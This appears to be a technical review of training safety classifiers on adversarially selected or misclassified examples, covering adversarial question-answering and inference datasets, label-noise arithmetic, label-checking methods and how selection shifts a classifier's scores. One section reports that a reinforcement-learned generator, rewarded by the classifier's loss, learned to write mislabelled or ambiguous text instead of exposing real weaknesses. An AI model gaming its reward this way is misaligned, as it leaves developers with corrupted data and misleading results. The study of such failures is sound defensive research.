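| RoBERTa trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF's failures | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.6 | 37.7 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 43.9 |
| BiDAF's failures | 64.8 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
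| BERT's failures | 59.5 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 45.8 |
| RoBERTa's failures | 56.2 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 30.2 | 43.6 |

After training on questions that BiDAF had failed, RoBERTa scored 29.0% on test questions that RoBERTa had failed, almost as high as the 30.2% it scored after training on RoBERTa's own failures. Its performance on SQuAD also suffered less, at 64.8% instead of 56.2%. A RoBERTa model trained on all of SQuAD could already answer 48.9% of the test questions that BiDAF had failed, so BiDAF's failures were a mixture of questions that RoBERTa could and could not answer. That mixture made a better training set than RoBERTa's failures alone, which agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' result.

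Using a weaker model to find failures can therefore help, but training a weak model on failures did not. After training on 10,000 of its own failures, BiDAF scored only 5.3% on new ones, compared with 7.1% after training on ordinary questions. Its score on SQuAD fell from 40.9% to 11.5%. The smallest CHILLGuard classifier also did worse after standard preference training made its generated data harder, so a very small safety classifier may need easier examples than a large one.

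The drop in performance on ordinary questions disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the failures to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions. RoBERTa scored 73.5% on SQuAD when trained with its own failures and 73.2% without them, while its score on those failures rose from 16.1% to 34.7%. The failures made up about a tenth of the combined set. The researchers discarded questions that failed to fool a model, so the experiment has no comparison with a random sample of the workers' attempts. It does show that a large set of ordinary examples can prevent the harm from training on failures.

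The questions a model gets wrong depend partly on the random seed used in training. When the researchers retrained each model on the same data with a different seed, the new BERT correctly answered 19.7% of the questions the old one had gotten wrong, and the new RoBERTa correctly answered 15.7%. A safety developer who retrains from scratch has the same problem, because her new classifier might have correctly classified some of the texts she kept as failures. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models to find failures, so that the selection depends less on one training run.

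But most failures are shared between models. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa and ELECTRA models trained on the original questions gave the exact answer to only 7.3% and 7.5% of the questions BERT failed. Shared failures are useful if the questions are hard, but the same overlap would appear if many of the questions were labelled with wrong answers.

### From three rounds to twenty

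A single round of selection may not fairly test training on misclassified examples, because a model's weaknesses change after retraining. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected data in three rounds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Workers tried to write statements that a model would label wrongly. The first round used BERT, and the next two used groups of RoBERTa models trained on data from earlier rounds. The rounds produced 162,865 training examples, including unsuccessful attempts to fool the model.

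Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on two sets of equal size to test whether adversarial data helps beyond adding more examples. One set had about 943,000 examples from the ordinary collections SNLI and MNLI. In the other, adversarial examples replaced about 17% of these. The replacement raised accuracy from 48.0% to 73.3% on development examples from the first adversarial round, from 24.8% to 42.4% on the second and from 31.1% to 40.5% on the third. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed within 0.1 points, so adversarial data can replace some ordinary data without loss there. However, the adversarial data included all the workers' attempts, not just the successful ones.

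A second experiment came closer to testing training on misclassified examples alone. The researchers compared examples that had fooled the model, and whose labels other people had confirmed, with an equal number of unverified examples, most of which the model had labelled correctly. The confirmed examples were much more useful for training. In later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples scored no better than chance.

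This result is less informative than it sounds because the test sets contained only confirmed failures. A model that perfectly copied the old one would score close to zero on them, however well it handled other text. Human checking also gave the failures an advantage. Workers confirmed the intended label for only about half of the apparent failures, and a developer who skipped that step would have trained on the rest too.

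The data did transfer between models. Workers wrote the third round against RoBERTa, and adding it to the other training data raised accuracy on that round's test from 33.4% to 46.1% for BERT and from 20.4% to 44.4% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa started below BERT, and below the 33% expected from guessing, because workers had chosen the test examples to fool it. For the same reason, a benchmark made from one safety classifier's failures can't fairly compare that classifier with others.

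In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to 20 rounds. To make that affordable, they used ten passages and two labels, "entailed" or "not entailed". One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and other workers checked all the labels. The researchers discarded statements whose labels remained in dispute, but kept those that had failed to fool the model.

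The final test was unusually good for a study of this kind because its examples were difficult but did not favour any of the three groups by design. The researchers and other experts wrote 1,000 new examples without trying to fool a model, then removed 21 that fewer than ten of 15 workers labelled correctly. For the first four rounds, training on statements written without a model gave the best accuracy. By the end, the model trained on data from the updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on those statements, with 6,911 confirmed examples, about 10% fewer. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent fell in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

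This seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues' losses on ordinary tests, but they trained on about three questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 statements for each. Workers without a model probably began to repeat themselves, while those writing against an updated model had a reason to try something new. The adversarial statements did have more varied vocabulary and grammar. Sorscher and colleagues' theory also predicts that difficult examples become more useful as the amount of data grows.

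For safety developers, the result supports steering the generator over many rounds, but not discarding the examples the classifier gets right, since the researchers kept those. It also provides little evidence about new subjects, because the test statements were about the same ten passages as the training data.

Researchers have also applied repeated rounds to harmful text. Kaushik and colleagues describe a 2019 study of offensive language by Dinan and colleagues, in which successive rounds of training on adversarial text made models harder to fool than training on ordinary text did. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked trained annotators to write and label about 40,000 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. About 15,000 of the entries were challenging modifications of other entries. Models trained on later rounds were harder to trick and did better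 on the test sets and on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech detectors.

Of the human-written datasets, this one is closest to a safety classifier's task, and HateCheck provides a test on examples the annotators didn't write. But comparing earlier and later rounds cannot separate the effect of targeting a model's weaknesses from the effects of careful annotation and more data. ToxiGen compares adversarial and ordinary toxic text more directly, using sets of equal size. Classifiers trained on either set did about equally well on human-written text.

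### Misclassified images with known labels

Labels are less of a problem when a program builds each example. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated road scenes by pasting pictures of cars onto 35 backgrounds and varying their positions, brightness and other features. Because the program placed each car, the correct label was always known. The researchers trained a car detector on 1,500 random scenes, and it reached about 98% precision and recall on 750 others.

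They then searched for scenes on which the original detector's precision or recall fell below 75% and added 750 of them to the training set. For comparison, they modified half of the original images by cropping, flipping and blurring them. They tested on a mixture of new scenes, found with four search methods, on which the original detector had also failed.

| Training data | Precision on failures | Recall on failures |
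|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With ordinary modifications | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With failures from a random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With failures from an evenly spread search | 79.8% | 88.3% |

Failures clearly did better than modified copies, but they were also new scenes and resembled the test. Adding 750 new random scenes would have shown how much of the benefit came from novelty and how much from selection. In a later experiment, a random search found 103 failures in 10,000 tries. At that rate, 750 random scenes would have included only about eight failures.

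Dreossi and colleagues checked for harm on ordinary scenes. Over three rounds, they trained 12 models with different amounts of added failures and tested them on the original 750 scenes. Recall rose in all 12 models. Precision rose in nine and fell by at most 0.2 points in the other three. Adding only failures did no visible damage in this setting, where the labels were correct and the original training scenes came from the same program as the test scenes and covered ordinary cases well.

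Finding failures took much longer with each round, however. The first round of generation took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. Searching the kinds of scenes where the detector had already failed was more efficient and found 329 failures in 10,000 tries. Training on 250 images from this search worked about as well as training on 750 random failures. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that includes the same procedure and lets users choose between searches that find varied failures and ones that quickly find similar failures.

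### Generating only from failures

A developer can also choose which seed examples to expand before generating any data. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on a small set of seed examples and tested it on the same set. GPT-3.5 then wrote one new example for each seed the model got wrong. The researchers added the new examples that passed checks on format and duplication, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated the process ten times. The method selects failed seeds but does not test whether the model gets the new examples wrong, so each pool is close to one that keeps all generated data.

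The researchers compared their method with a version of AugGPT, an earlier method, that used the same prompts to expand every seed once. Both methods started from 100 seeds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about legal cases. The researchers also ran their method in a single round, with several new examples for each failure.

| Method | GSM8K: examples added | GSM8K: accuracy | CaseHOLD: examples added | CaseHOLD: accuracy |
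|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0 | 1.59% | 0 | 28.78% |
| All seeds, one round | 500 | 18.12% | 200 | 63.42% |
| Failed seeds, one round | 490 | 16.30% | 276 | 59.94% |
| Failed seeds, ten rounds | 471 | 23.73% | 198 | 64.50% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain over AugGPT to targeting the seeds the model got wrong, but targeting did worse than expanding every seed when they ran a single round, and the improvement appeared only with ten. The study did not test expanding randomly chosen seeds over ten rounds, which would show whether targeting matters or repeated generation is enough. Targeting might need repetition because each retrained model fails on different seeds, so the new examples end up covering more of them.

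How the researchers chose the final model also favours the ten-round version. GSM8K has no separate development set, so they reported the best test result among the rounds. The best of ten results is usually higher than a single result, even if the extra rounds add nothing. On CaseHOLD, which has a development set, the ten-round version's advantage over expanding every seed was only 1.1 points.

The differences between LLM2LLM and AugGPT were larger but uneven on three classification tasks. On SNIPS, which sorts requests to a voice assistant, accuracy was 92.14% with LLM2LLM and 89.86% with AugGPT. On SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of sentences, accuracy was 92.66% with LLM2LLM and 88.07% with AugGPT. On TREC, which sorts questions, it was 78.80% with LLM2LLM and 32.80% with AugGPT, but adding a similar number of real examples gave 89.20%. These experiments started with only 20 to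 70 seeds, so a few good examples could make a large difference.

LLM2LLM helped much less when the seed set was large. With 225 CaseHOLD seeds, it raised accuracy from 33.94% to 66.50%, but with 45,000 seeds, accuracy rose only from 87.94% to 88.14%. DuoGuard started with about 2 million seeds and still gained a lot, perhaps because few of them were in the languages it needed to improve. The number of seeds for each language or type of harm may therefore be a better guide to the likely gain than the total number.

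### Keeping what the models get right

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and other researchers later tested a filter that is almost the reverse of keeping only misclassified examples. They trained a generator on ordinary questions and on the questions that had fooled models in *Beat the AI*. For each passage, one model chose a possible answer and the generator wrote a question to match. Six question-answering models, trained with different random seeds, then tried to answer the question.

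One filter kept a question only if all six models gave the intended answer. Another method kept the intended answer if at least five models gave it. Otherwise, it relabeled the question with an answer that at least two models agreed on, or discarded the question if no two agreed. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each resulting set, without any human-written questions, and measured the percentage of its answers that were exact matches.

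| Synthetic training data | Questions | SQuAD | BiDAF's failures | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 566,730 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 25.2 |
| All six models correct | 250,188 | 74.2 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 31.9 |
| Relabelled by the models | 528,694 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 35.2 |

Discarding every question that at least one model got wrong removed 56% of the pool and improved all four scores. The gain was 6.7 points even on human-written questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Many of the discarded questions probably had wrong answers attached. Relabelling restored most of them and raised scores further on the two hardest tests, which suggests some were useful once their labels were corrected. Training only on misclassified examples would have kept the questions the models got wrong and left their labels unchanged.

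The all-correct filter's advantage on the hardest test was much smaller when the researchers limited each training set to 15,000 questions. It scored 22.3% on RoBERTa's failures, compared with 20.6% for a filter based on the generator's confidence. That 1.7-point difference could easily be chance, since in the full-sized experiments a run that removed only five of the 566,730 questions scored up to 1.4 points higher than the unfiltered one. On SQuAD, the all-correct filter still led 70.4% to 65.0%.

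The finished system was trained on relabelled synthetic questions, then on human-written ones. Crowdworkers writing new questions to fool it succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained only on the human-written questions. The same synthetic data, although relabelled by RoBERTa models, also raised ELECTRA's score on RoBERTa's failures from 46.9% to 50.1% in a single training run. But adding 1.5 million synthetic questions about other passages made the RoBERTa system easier to fool, and crowdworkers then succeeded 12.3% of the time.

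### From these tasks to safety classifiers

Ordinary training data should also protect safety classifiers, because the protection appears in both text and images and doesn't depend on the particular task. But it applies only to the kinds of text that the data cover. For example, two million English seeds may do little to protect a classifier from a distorted set of failures in another language.

Examples selected for one model's errors should also help train another model, at least when the second is as capable as the first. The evidence is weaker for a small classifier trained on a larger one's errors. When BiDAF was trained only on questions that BERT or RoBERTa had answered incorrectly, it gained little and lost most of its ability to answer ordinary questions.

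The size of the losses is harder to predict. A question-answering model can be wrong in many ways, so learning the right answer to one question need not reverse its answers to others. When there are only two labels, training on any failure pushes the classifier towards the opposite of its old decision, which could make a set of failures more damaging. The texts that better classifiers get wrong may also be stranger. In *Beat the AI*, models did worse on ordinary questions as the model used to select their training data got stronger.

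Which test matters depends on how people will use the classifier. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot searches for failures, much as the crowdworkers did, so a gain on new adversarial examples is valuable even if it doesn't extend to other text. Most users aren't trying to fool the classifier, and for them lower accuracy on ordinary messages means more false alarms or missed warnings. A developer whose classifier serves both groups needs to test it on adversarial examples that people wrote against the retrained classifier and on ordinary messages that nobody selected for difficulty.

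## How many of the misclassified examples are simply mislabelled?

When a classifier disagrees with an assigned label, one of the two is wrong, and training only on misclassified examples means always assuming the label is right. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the classifier is 95% accurate, half of the examples added this way are mislabelled. That share rises as the classifier improves, so later rounds add worse data unless the developer checks the labels. Several kinds of check help, but some also remove examples that the classifier really did get wrong.

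### Counting the wrong labels

Let e be the label noise, and let a be the classifier's accuracy measured against the true labels. Assume for now that the two kinds of error are independent. The label is wrong and the classifier right for a share ea of the pool, and the label is right and the classifier wrong for a share (1 − e)(1 − a). Misclassified-only adds both groups, so the mislabelled share of what it adds is

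ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

| Label noise | 80% accurate classifier | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 18% | 47% | 81% | 96% |

The bottom row is plausible, since Hartvigsen and colleagues' annotators found that about 18% of GPT-3's ordinary statements were mislabelled. In every row, more than half of the misclassified examples are mislabelled once the classifier is more accurate than the labels.

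In the 10,000-text example, the classifier disagrees with 800 labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.05), solving ea + (1 − e)(1 − a) = 0.08 gives a true accuracy of a = 96.7%. Of the 800 disagreements, 483 are mislabelled examples and 317 are real classifier errors. The whole pool contains 500 wrong labels, so keeping only the misclassified examples retains 97% of the wrong labels and about 3% of the correct ones. Keeping everything would add 17 more wrong labels and 9,183 more correct ones.

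The 483 wrong labels make up about 1% of the enlarged training set, and correct seed examples will counteract many of them. Wrong labels do the most damage where seed examples are scarce, as in a new language, because misclassified examples may make up most of the training data there.

The formula also affects when to stop running rounds. As the classifier approaches perfect accuracy, its disagreement rate approaches e instead of zero. A developer who continues until the failures disappear will eventually add almost only mislabelled examples. She can't detect this with a held-out set from the same generator. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one language model produced and screened both the training and the test examples, so accuracy there measures agreement with that model.

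### When the label and the classifier make the same mistake

Errors are rarely independent, because a coded or ambiguous text can mislead both the generator and the classifier. Let j be the share of the pool on which both are wrong. With two labels they then agree, so misclassified-only leaves those texts out. The mislabelled share of what it adds becomes

(e − j) / ((e − j) + (1 − a − j)).

When the label and the classifier are both wrong about an example, they agree, so the example isn't counted as misclassified. Such shared mistakes remove equal numbers of mislabelled examples and real classifier errors from the misclassified set, which pushes the mislabelled share away from one half. Let j be the share of all examples where both are wrong, and assume 5% label noise again. With an 80% accurate classifier, raising j from 1% (its value under independence) to 3% lowers the mislabelled share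 from 17% to 11%. With a 99% accurate classifier, raising j from 0.05% to 0.5% increases it from 84% to 90%. With a 95% accurate classifier, it stays at one half whatever j is. Correlated mistakes therefore make the misclassified set cleaner in early rounds, when the classifier is less accurate than the labels, but noisier in later rounds, when it is more accurate.

Neither rule corrects mistakes that the generator and the classifier share. If both label news reports about weapons as unsafe, training only on misclassified examples discards those reports and leaves the error in place, while training on all the data reinforces it.

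Label noise can also differ between the classes. For GPT-3's ordinary statements, annotators confirmed 67.7% of the toxic labels and 95.2% of the benign ones. If a classifier were 90% accurate on each group, 81% of the failures labelled "toxic" would be mislabelled, compared with 31% of those labelled "benign". Most of the "toxic" failures would be harmless text, so training on them would teach the classifier to raise false alarms.

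### How generated text gets the wrong label

Some mislabelled examples are refusals. A developer asks a generator to write a harmful request, the generator apologises instead, and the apology is labelled "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual safety classifiers, notes that models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, so its developers used models without that training. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which needed toxic posts rewritten politely, chose GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini still returned safety messages for some posts. Any reasonable classifier would classify an apology as safe, so training only on misclassified examples would select nearly all the refusals labelled "unsafe".

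Examples can also end up mislabelled when a model rewrites a seed, because the new text keeps the old label even if its meaning has changed. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) gives an example from back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. The original message used "gay" as an insult, and the new version dropped the word but kept the label "hate". People who checked the rewritten texts found that such changes happened mostly to hateful ones. This makes sense, since a small change is more likely to make an insult harmless than to turn a harmless message into an insult.

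Some texts have no single correct label. *PersonaHate* (2026) lists reclaimed slurs, quotations and replies to hate speech among the cases that remain hard even when several models judge them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) also points out that one platform's policy may forbid what another's explicitly permits.

Qwen3Guard's developers trained classifiers on half of their data with different proportions of safe and unsafe text, then used them to label the other half. Where the predictions conflicted, they assigned a third label, "controversial". On ToxicChat, their 4-billion-parameter classifier had an F1 of 80.9 when they counted controversial texts as safe and 66.2 when they counted them as unsafe. On Aegis, a benchmark with a stricter policy, it had an F1 of 75.3 when they counted these texts as safe and 90.9 when they counted them as unsafe. A classifier's answer can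 be wrong under one policy and correct under another, and adding such examples to the training set changes the policy the classifier follows.

### Rewarding the generator for the classifier's loss

A generator can also learn to produce wrong labels. Suppose its reward is the classifier's loss. If it writes a correctly labelled borderline text and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.69. If it writes an obviously unsafe text when prompted for a safe one, a good classifier might give "safe" a probability of 0.01, and the reward is 4.61. Contradicting the label is easier than finding a subtle weakness and brings almost seven times the reward, and that reward grows as the classifier improves.

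This happened to the generator in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, the Apple study in which further reinforcement learning worsened the classifier. The prompts made the shortcut easy. To get safe text, the researchers asked only for a prompt that sounded as if a person had written it, and only a general instruction to be respectful and harmless indicated that the text should be safe.

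The researchers' printed examples are less clear-cut than their description of them. One text labelled safe is a request for ways to manipulate people into believing that something is happening, which contradicts its label. Another is a request for a research paper on green energy, which is consistent with its label. A third, "Can you show me how to do it myself?", could be safe or unsafe, depending on what "it" refers to. The generator seems to have learned to write text that is too ambiguous to label as well as text that is mislabelled, and both raise the loss without exposing a real weakness.

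DuoGuard's harm ratings reduce this risk, but they come from the untuned generator, so they will miss any text that it also misjudges.

### Voting by several models

The simplest check is to label each example with several language models and take the majority label. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, reducing label noise from 10% to 2.8% lowers the share of misclassified examples that are mislabelled from 68% to 35%.

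Qwen3Guard's developers labelled their data by a vote among several Qwen models and report an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. On a balanced set with equal precision and recall, an F1 of 0.9 means that 10% of labels are wrong, so most of the examples that a good classifier seems to get wrong could still be mislabelled. They then split the data in half and used a model trained on each half to correct the labels in the other. This raised average F1 by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the task and on how they counted controversial texts.

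Results on other tasks are mixed. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes work by Horych and colleagues, who produced 48,330 media bias labels by having three language models vote. Classifiers trained on those labels performed as well as classifiers trained on human labels, and outperformed the individual labelling models on several measures.

In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in 6 of 60 medical training items, and two language-model judges each caught only three of the six. Six errors are too few to estimate the judges' miss rate precisely, but a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters miss. Models from one family, like the Qwen voters, probably share more mistakes than unrelated models do.

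### Debating the label

Mazza and Levi presented their debate method, BARRED, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The generator writes a text close to the boundary of a policy, with an assigned label and a justification. One copy of a language model, the advocate, always argues for that label. Two other copies act as judges, and the text passes if both accept the label within two rounds. Otherwise the generator revises the text in response to the judges' objections and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

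Mazza and Levi compared classifiers trained with this check, with no check, and with self-refinement, in which a single model criticises and revises its own text.

| Check on the training data | Accuracy on human test set | Accuracy on synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| Self-refinement | 53% | 65% |

A gain of 27 points on human test data is far too large to be due to the choice of test examples. Most developers would probably see a smaller gain, because these classifiers were trained only on synthetic text, with no labelled seeds to counteract the errors, and the generator was meant to produce borderline cases, where wrong labels are most common. Self-refinement did no better than no check, which Mazza and Levi attribute to a lone model's tendency to reinforce its first judgement.

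The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the arguing, because it didn't include a comparison with a plain vote by the two judges, and the revisions changed the texts as well as checking their labels. One policy covered customers who repeat or rephrase the same message three times. The generator wrote three questions about a bet, two of them opposite in meaning, as an example that should not count as repetition. The judges could not agree, so the generator removed one question. This made the label clearer but moved the text further from the boundary, making it less likely to reveal a weakness in the classifier.

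The advocate could also persuade the judges to accept a wrong label. In one debate, a judge first called a factual explanation of a vaccine ingredient "health advice", then changed its answer after the advocate and the other judge argued against it, though the final answer looks right in this case.

### Reviewing the disagreements by hand

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured how often a label is wrong when language models disagree with it. They had four models relabel 640 examples from four existing datasets, whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Two of the researchers, who saw neither the original label nor the models' combined answer, then judged every example on which the two differed.

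| Dataset | Models disagree with label | Label is wrong | Mislabelled share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These are not safety datasets, but the shares are in the range the formula predicts for moderately good labels and models. Nie and colleagues' reviewers also confirmed the intended label for only about half of the apparent failures they checked. Nahum and colleagues did not review the examples on which the models agreed with the label, so the error rates leave out any mistakes that the models and labels shared.

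Selecting only the misclassified examples is a good way to decide what to review. In the 10,000-text example, a reviewer who reads the 800 misclassified texts sees 483 of the pool's 500 wrong labels. Correcting those labels adds little to training, since the classifier already gives the correct answer, but the other 317 texts are genuine failures. The reviewer makes about 2.5 judgements for each one. With 5% label noise and a 99% accurate classifier, that rises to about six.

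The reviewers need to know the policy well. Nahum and colleagues' two experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples at first and 93.2% after discussing their differences. Crowd workers with minimal screening agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

### Discarding the highest-loss tail

A good classifier is usually confident about the true label of a mislabelled text, so the text has a high loss. Nahum and colleagues found that when their group of models was more than 95% confident in a different label, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Removing such examples from the training data, or switching their labels, improved a fine-tuned model by up to 4%. Doing the same to random examples gave no such benefit. When the models were highly confident, switching labels worked better than removing examples, probably because it kept more of the data.

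Up to a third of those confident disagreements still had correct labels. In a safety pool, these correctly labelled examples would include unsafe requests that the classifier confidently classifies as safe, the failures a developer most needs to fix. Loss alone cannot distinguish these examples from mislabelled texts, and a fixed cut-off like the Apple study's can remove every failure in the pool.

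The Apple researchers also tried to find a natural cut-off by adding a term to the training objective that spreads out the losses, so that suspicious examples form a separate group with the highest average loss. They then discarded that group. When they cleaned their original training data this way, F1 rose on all four benchmarks but AUPR fell slightly on two.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a newer method, which compares the gradients that each training example produces under its assigned label and under the closest alternative. Of the examples it counts as mislabelled, 93% actually are, and it flags at most 1.0% of a clean training set. It needs no verified labels and checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute. A developer could therefore add her failures to the training set, retrain and check the labels with this method. But it could still flag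 100 texts in a clean pool of 10,000, and if those are mostly genuine failures, she could lose a large part of the 317.

### Checking with a model that resembles the classifier

Round-trip filtering sends each generated text back to a model and keeps it only if the model predicts the assigned label. *JurEE not Judges*, which describes a set of small classifiers for a bank's chatbots, uses a language model for this step. People then review uncertain cases, aiming to check almost every synthetic example. The finished system scored an F1 of 0.92 on its own test set, but the paper does not test the filter separately.

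If the checker is the current classifier, round-trip filtering keeps exactly the examples that misclassified-only training discards, so a developer who applies both has no examples left. Other checkers fall between being identical to the classifier and being fully independent of it. The table shows the results of applying several checkers to the 800 apparent failures. The similar checker correctly labels 30% of the texts that the classifier genuinely gets wrong and 99% of the mislabelled texts, which the classifier also gets right.

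| Checker | Genuine failures kept | Mislabelled texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 317 | 483 |
| 97% accurate, independent errors | 307 | 14 |
| Similar to the classifier | 95 | 5 |
| The classifier itself | 0 | 0 |

About 5% of the labels that the similar checker keeps are wrong, compared with 4% for the independent checker, so a developer who looked only at label noise would see little difference between them. But the similar checker also discards 70% of the useful examples. This loss is likely when the checker and the classifier share a base model or training data.

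*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) describes a filter of this kind. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 seed posts, generated 100,000 new posts in each of 16 set-ups, and kept those to which the classifier assigned the requested label. In two set-ups, only about 300 of the 50,000 posts requested as hateful passed. The generator may have written mostly harmless posts, or the classifier may have missed hateful ones, and the filter cannot distinguish between the two cases.

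Agreement did not guarantee good data either. Annotators read 1,120 of the posts that passed and found that all of those from four set-ups were nonsense, while between 74% and 96% of those from the others had correct labels. Most of the augmented classifiers still beat one trained on the seeds alone, but word-level changes to the seeds, such as synonym swaps, gave a higher overall F1 than any of the generated sets.

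### What a verifier must achieve

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a check has to be. Let φ be the probability that a verifier keeps a correctly labelled example and ψ the probability that it keeps a mislabelled one. They define a breakdown point

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

In the paper's model, a linear classifier trains only on the examples the verifier keeps. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if label noise is below p* and gets everything wrong if the noise is above it. Noise is below p* when correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. The last two rows below apply the formula to a model with accuracy a and independent errors.

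| Rule | φ | ψ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-all | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep if the model agrees with the label | a | 1 − a | a |
| Misclassified-only | 1 − a | a | 1 − a |

With a 95% accurate classifier, training only on misclassified examples breaks down at 5% label noise, a tenth of the level at which training on all the generated data does. Correctly labelled seeds would prevent the total reversal that the theorem predicts, at least for the kinds of text they cover.

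An imperfect verifier can still be useful. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, where a program can check every answer, and then trained new models on its output. Without verification, a new model did worse than the original even with 10 million examples. With the same amount of verified data, a new model did better than the original once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and a little over half of the wrong ones.

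A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In an experiment on news summaries written by Llama 2, using Llama 3 to select summaries worked about as well as selecting them at random, although Llama 3 writes better summaries. When Llama 2 selected from its own summaries, the resulting model beat the original. Feng and colleagues could calculate p* before training, and its values matched this order.

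A safety developer can estimate φ and ψ by hand-labelling a small sample of the failures. She should sample from the failures rather than the whole pool because a checker that does well on the pool may do badly on the failures. Suppose she labels 200 failures and finds that 79 had correct labels and 121 had wrong ones. If her checker keeps 70 of the 79 and 12 of the 121, the mislabelled share falls from about 60% to 15%, and she loses only nine genuine failures.

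## How does keeping only failures change what the classifier learns?

Even if every label is correct, training only on misclassified texts leaves out the generated texts that the classifier got right, so the new training set overstates how often the classifier is wrong. This does little harm on clearly worded texts, but on ambiguous ones the retrained classifier can reverse decisions that were right most of the time. Keeping some of the correctly classified texts prevents much of the damage. One production classifier trained this way caught more harmful text and raised fewer false alarms than a version trained on the hard examples alone.

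### From 10% unsafe to 40%

Suppose every label is correct, but the classifier cannot tell safe and unsafe versions of one kind of prompt apart, such as questions about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Suppose also that 10% of these questions are unsafe and the rest come from people such as worried parents and nurses. The seed data contain 200 of them, 20 unsafe and 180 safe. The classifier gives them all a score of about 0.1 and labels them safe, which is the best single label for the whole group.

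The developer generates 1,000 more questions, of which 100 are unsafe. Under keep-all, 120 of the 1,200 questions in the training set are unsafe, which is still 10%. Misclassified-only adds only the 100 unsafe questions, so 120 of 300 are unsafe, or 40%. A classifier retrained on that smaller set will give these questions a score of about 0.4. An operator who flags anything scoring above 0.3 would now flag all of them, with nine false alarms for every unsafe question caught.

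If the seed data had contained only 50 such questions, 105 of 150 would now be unsafe. The score would rise to 0.7, and the classifier would block the whole group even at a threshold of 0.5. With 200 seeds, the classifier blocks the group one round later, when 220 of 400 questions are unsafe.

### The selection formula

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, give the general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem. They wanted to fit logistic regression to a small part of a large dataset without biasing the result. For a text x,

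odds of "unsafe" among kept texts = true odds × P(kept | x, unsafe) / P(kept | x, safe).

Under keep-all, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Under misclassified-only, it is infinite wherever the classifier predicts "safe" and zero wherever it predicts "unsafe", so the failures alone contradict the classifier everywhere. The seed data make the ratio finite. If the training set has n seed examples of some kind, and the developer generates N more with the same share of unsafe texts, the factor is

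(n + N)/n = 1 + N/n.

Keeping only failures multiplies the true odds by this factor where the classifier predicts "safe" and divides them by it where the classifier predicts "unsafe". In the example, the factor is 6 with 200 seeds and 21 with 50. The table applies the factor to other kinds of prompt, again with 1,000 generated texts of each kind. The last three columns give the score the retrained classifier learns.

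| Truly unsafe | Old prediction | Keep-all | Misclassified-only, 200 seeds | Misclassified-only, 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | safe | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2% | safe | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 10% | safe | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 30% | safe | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
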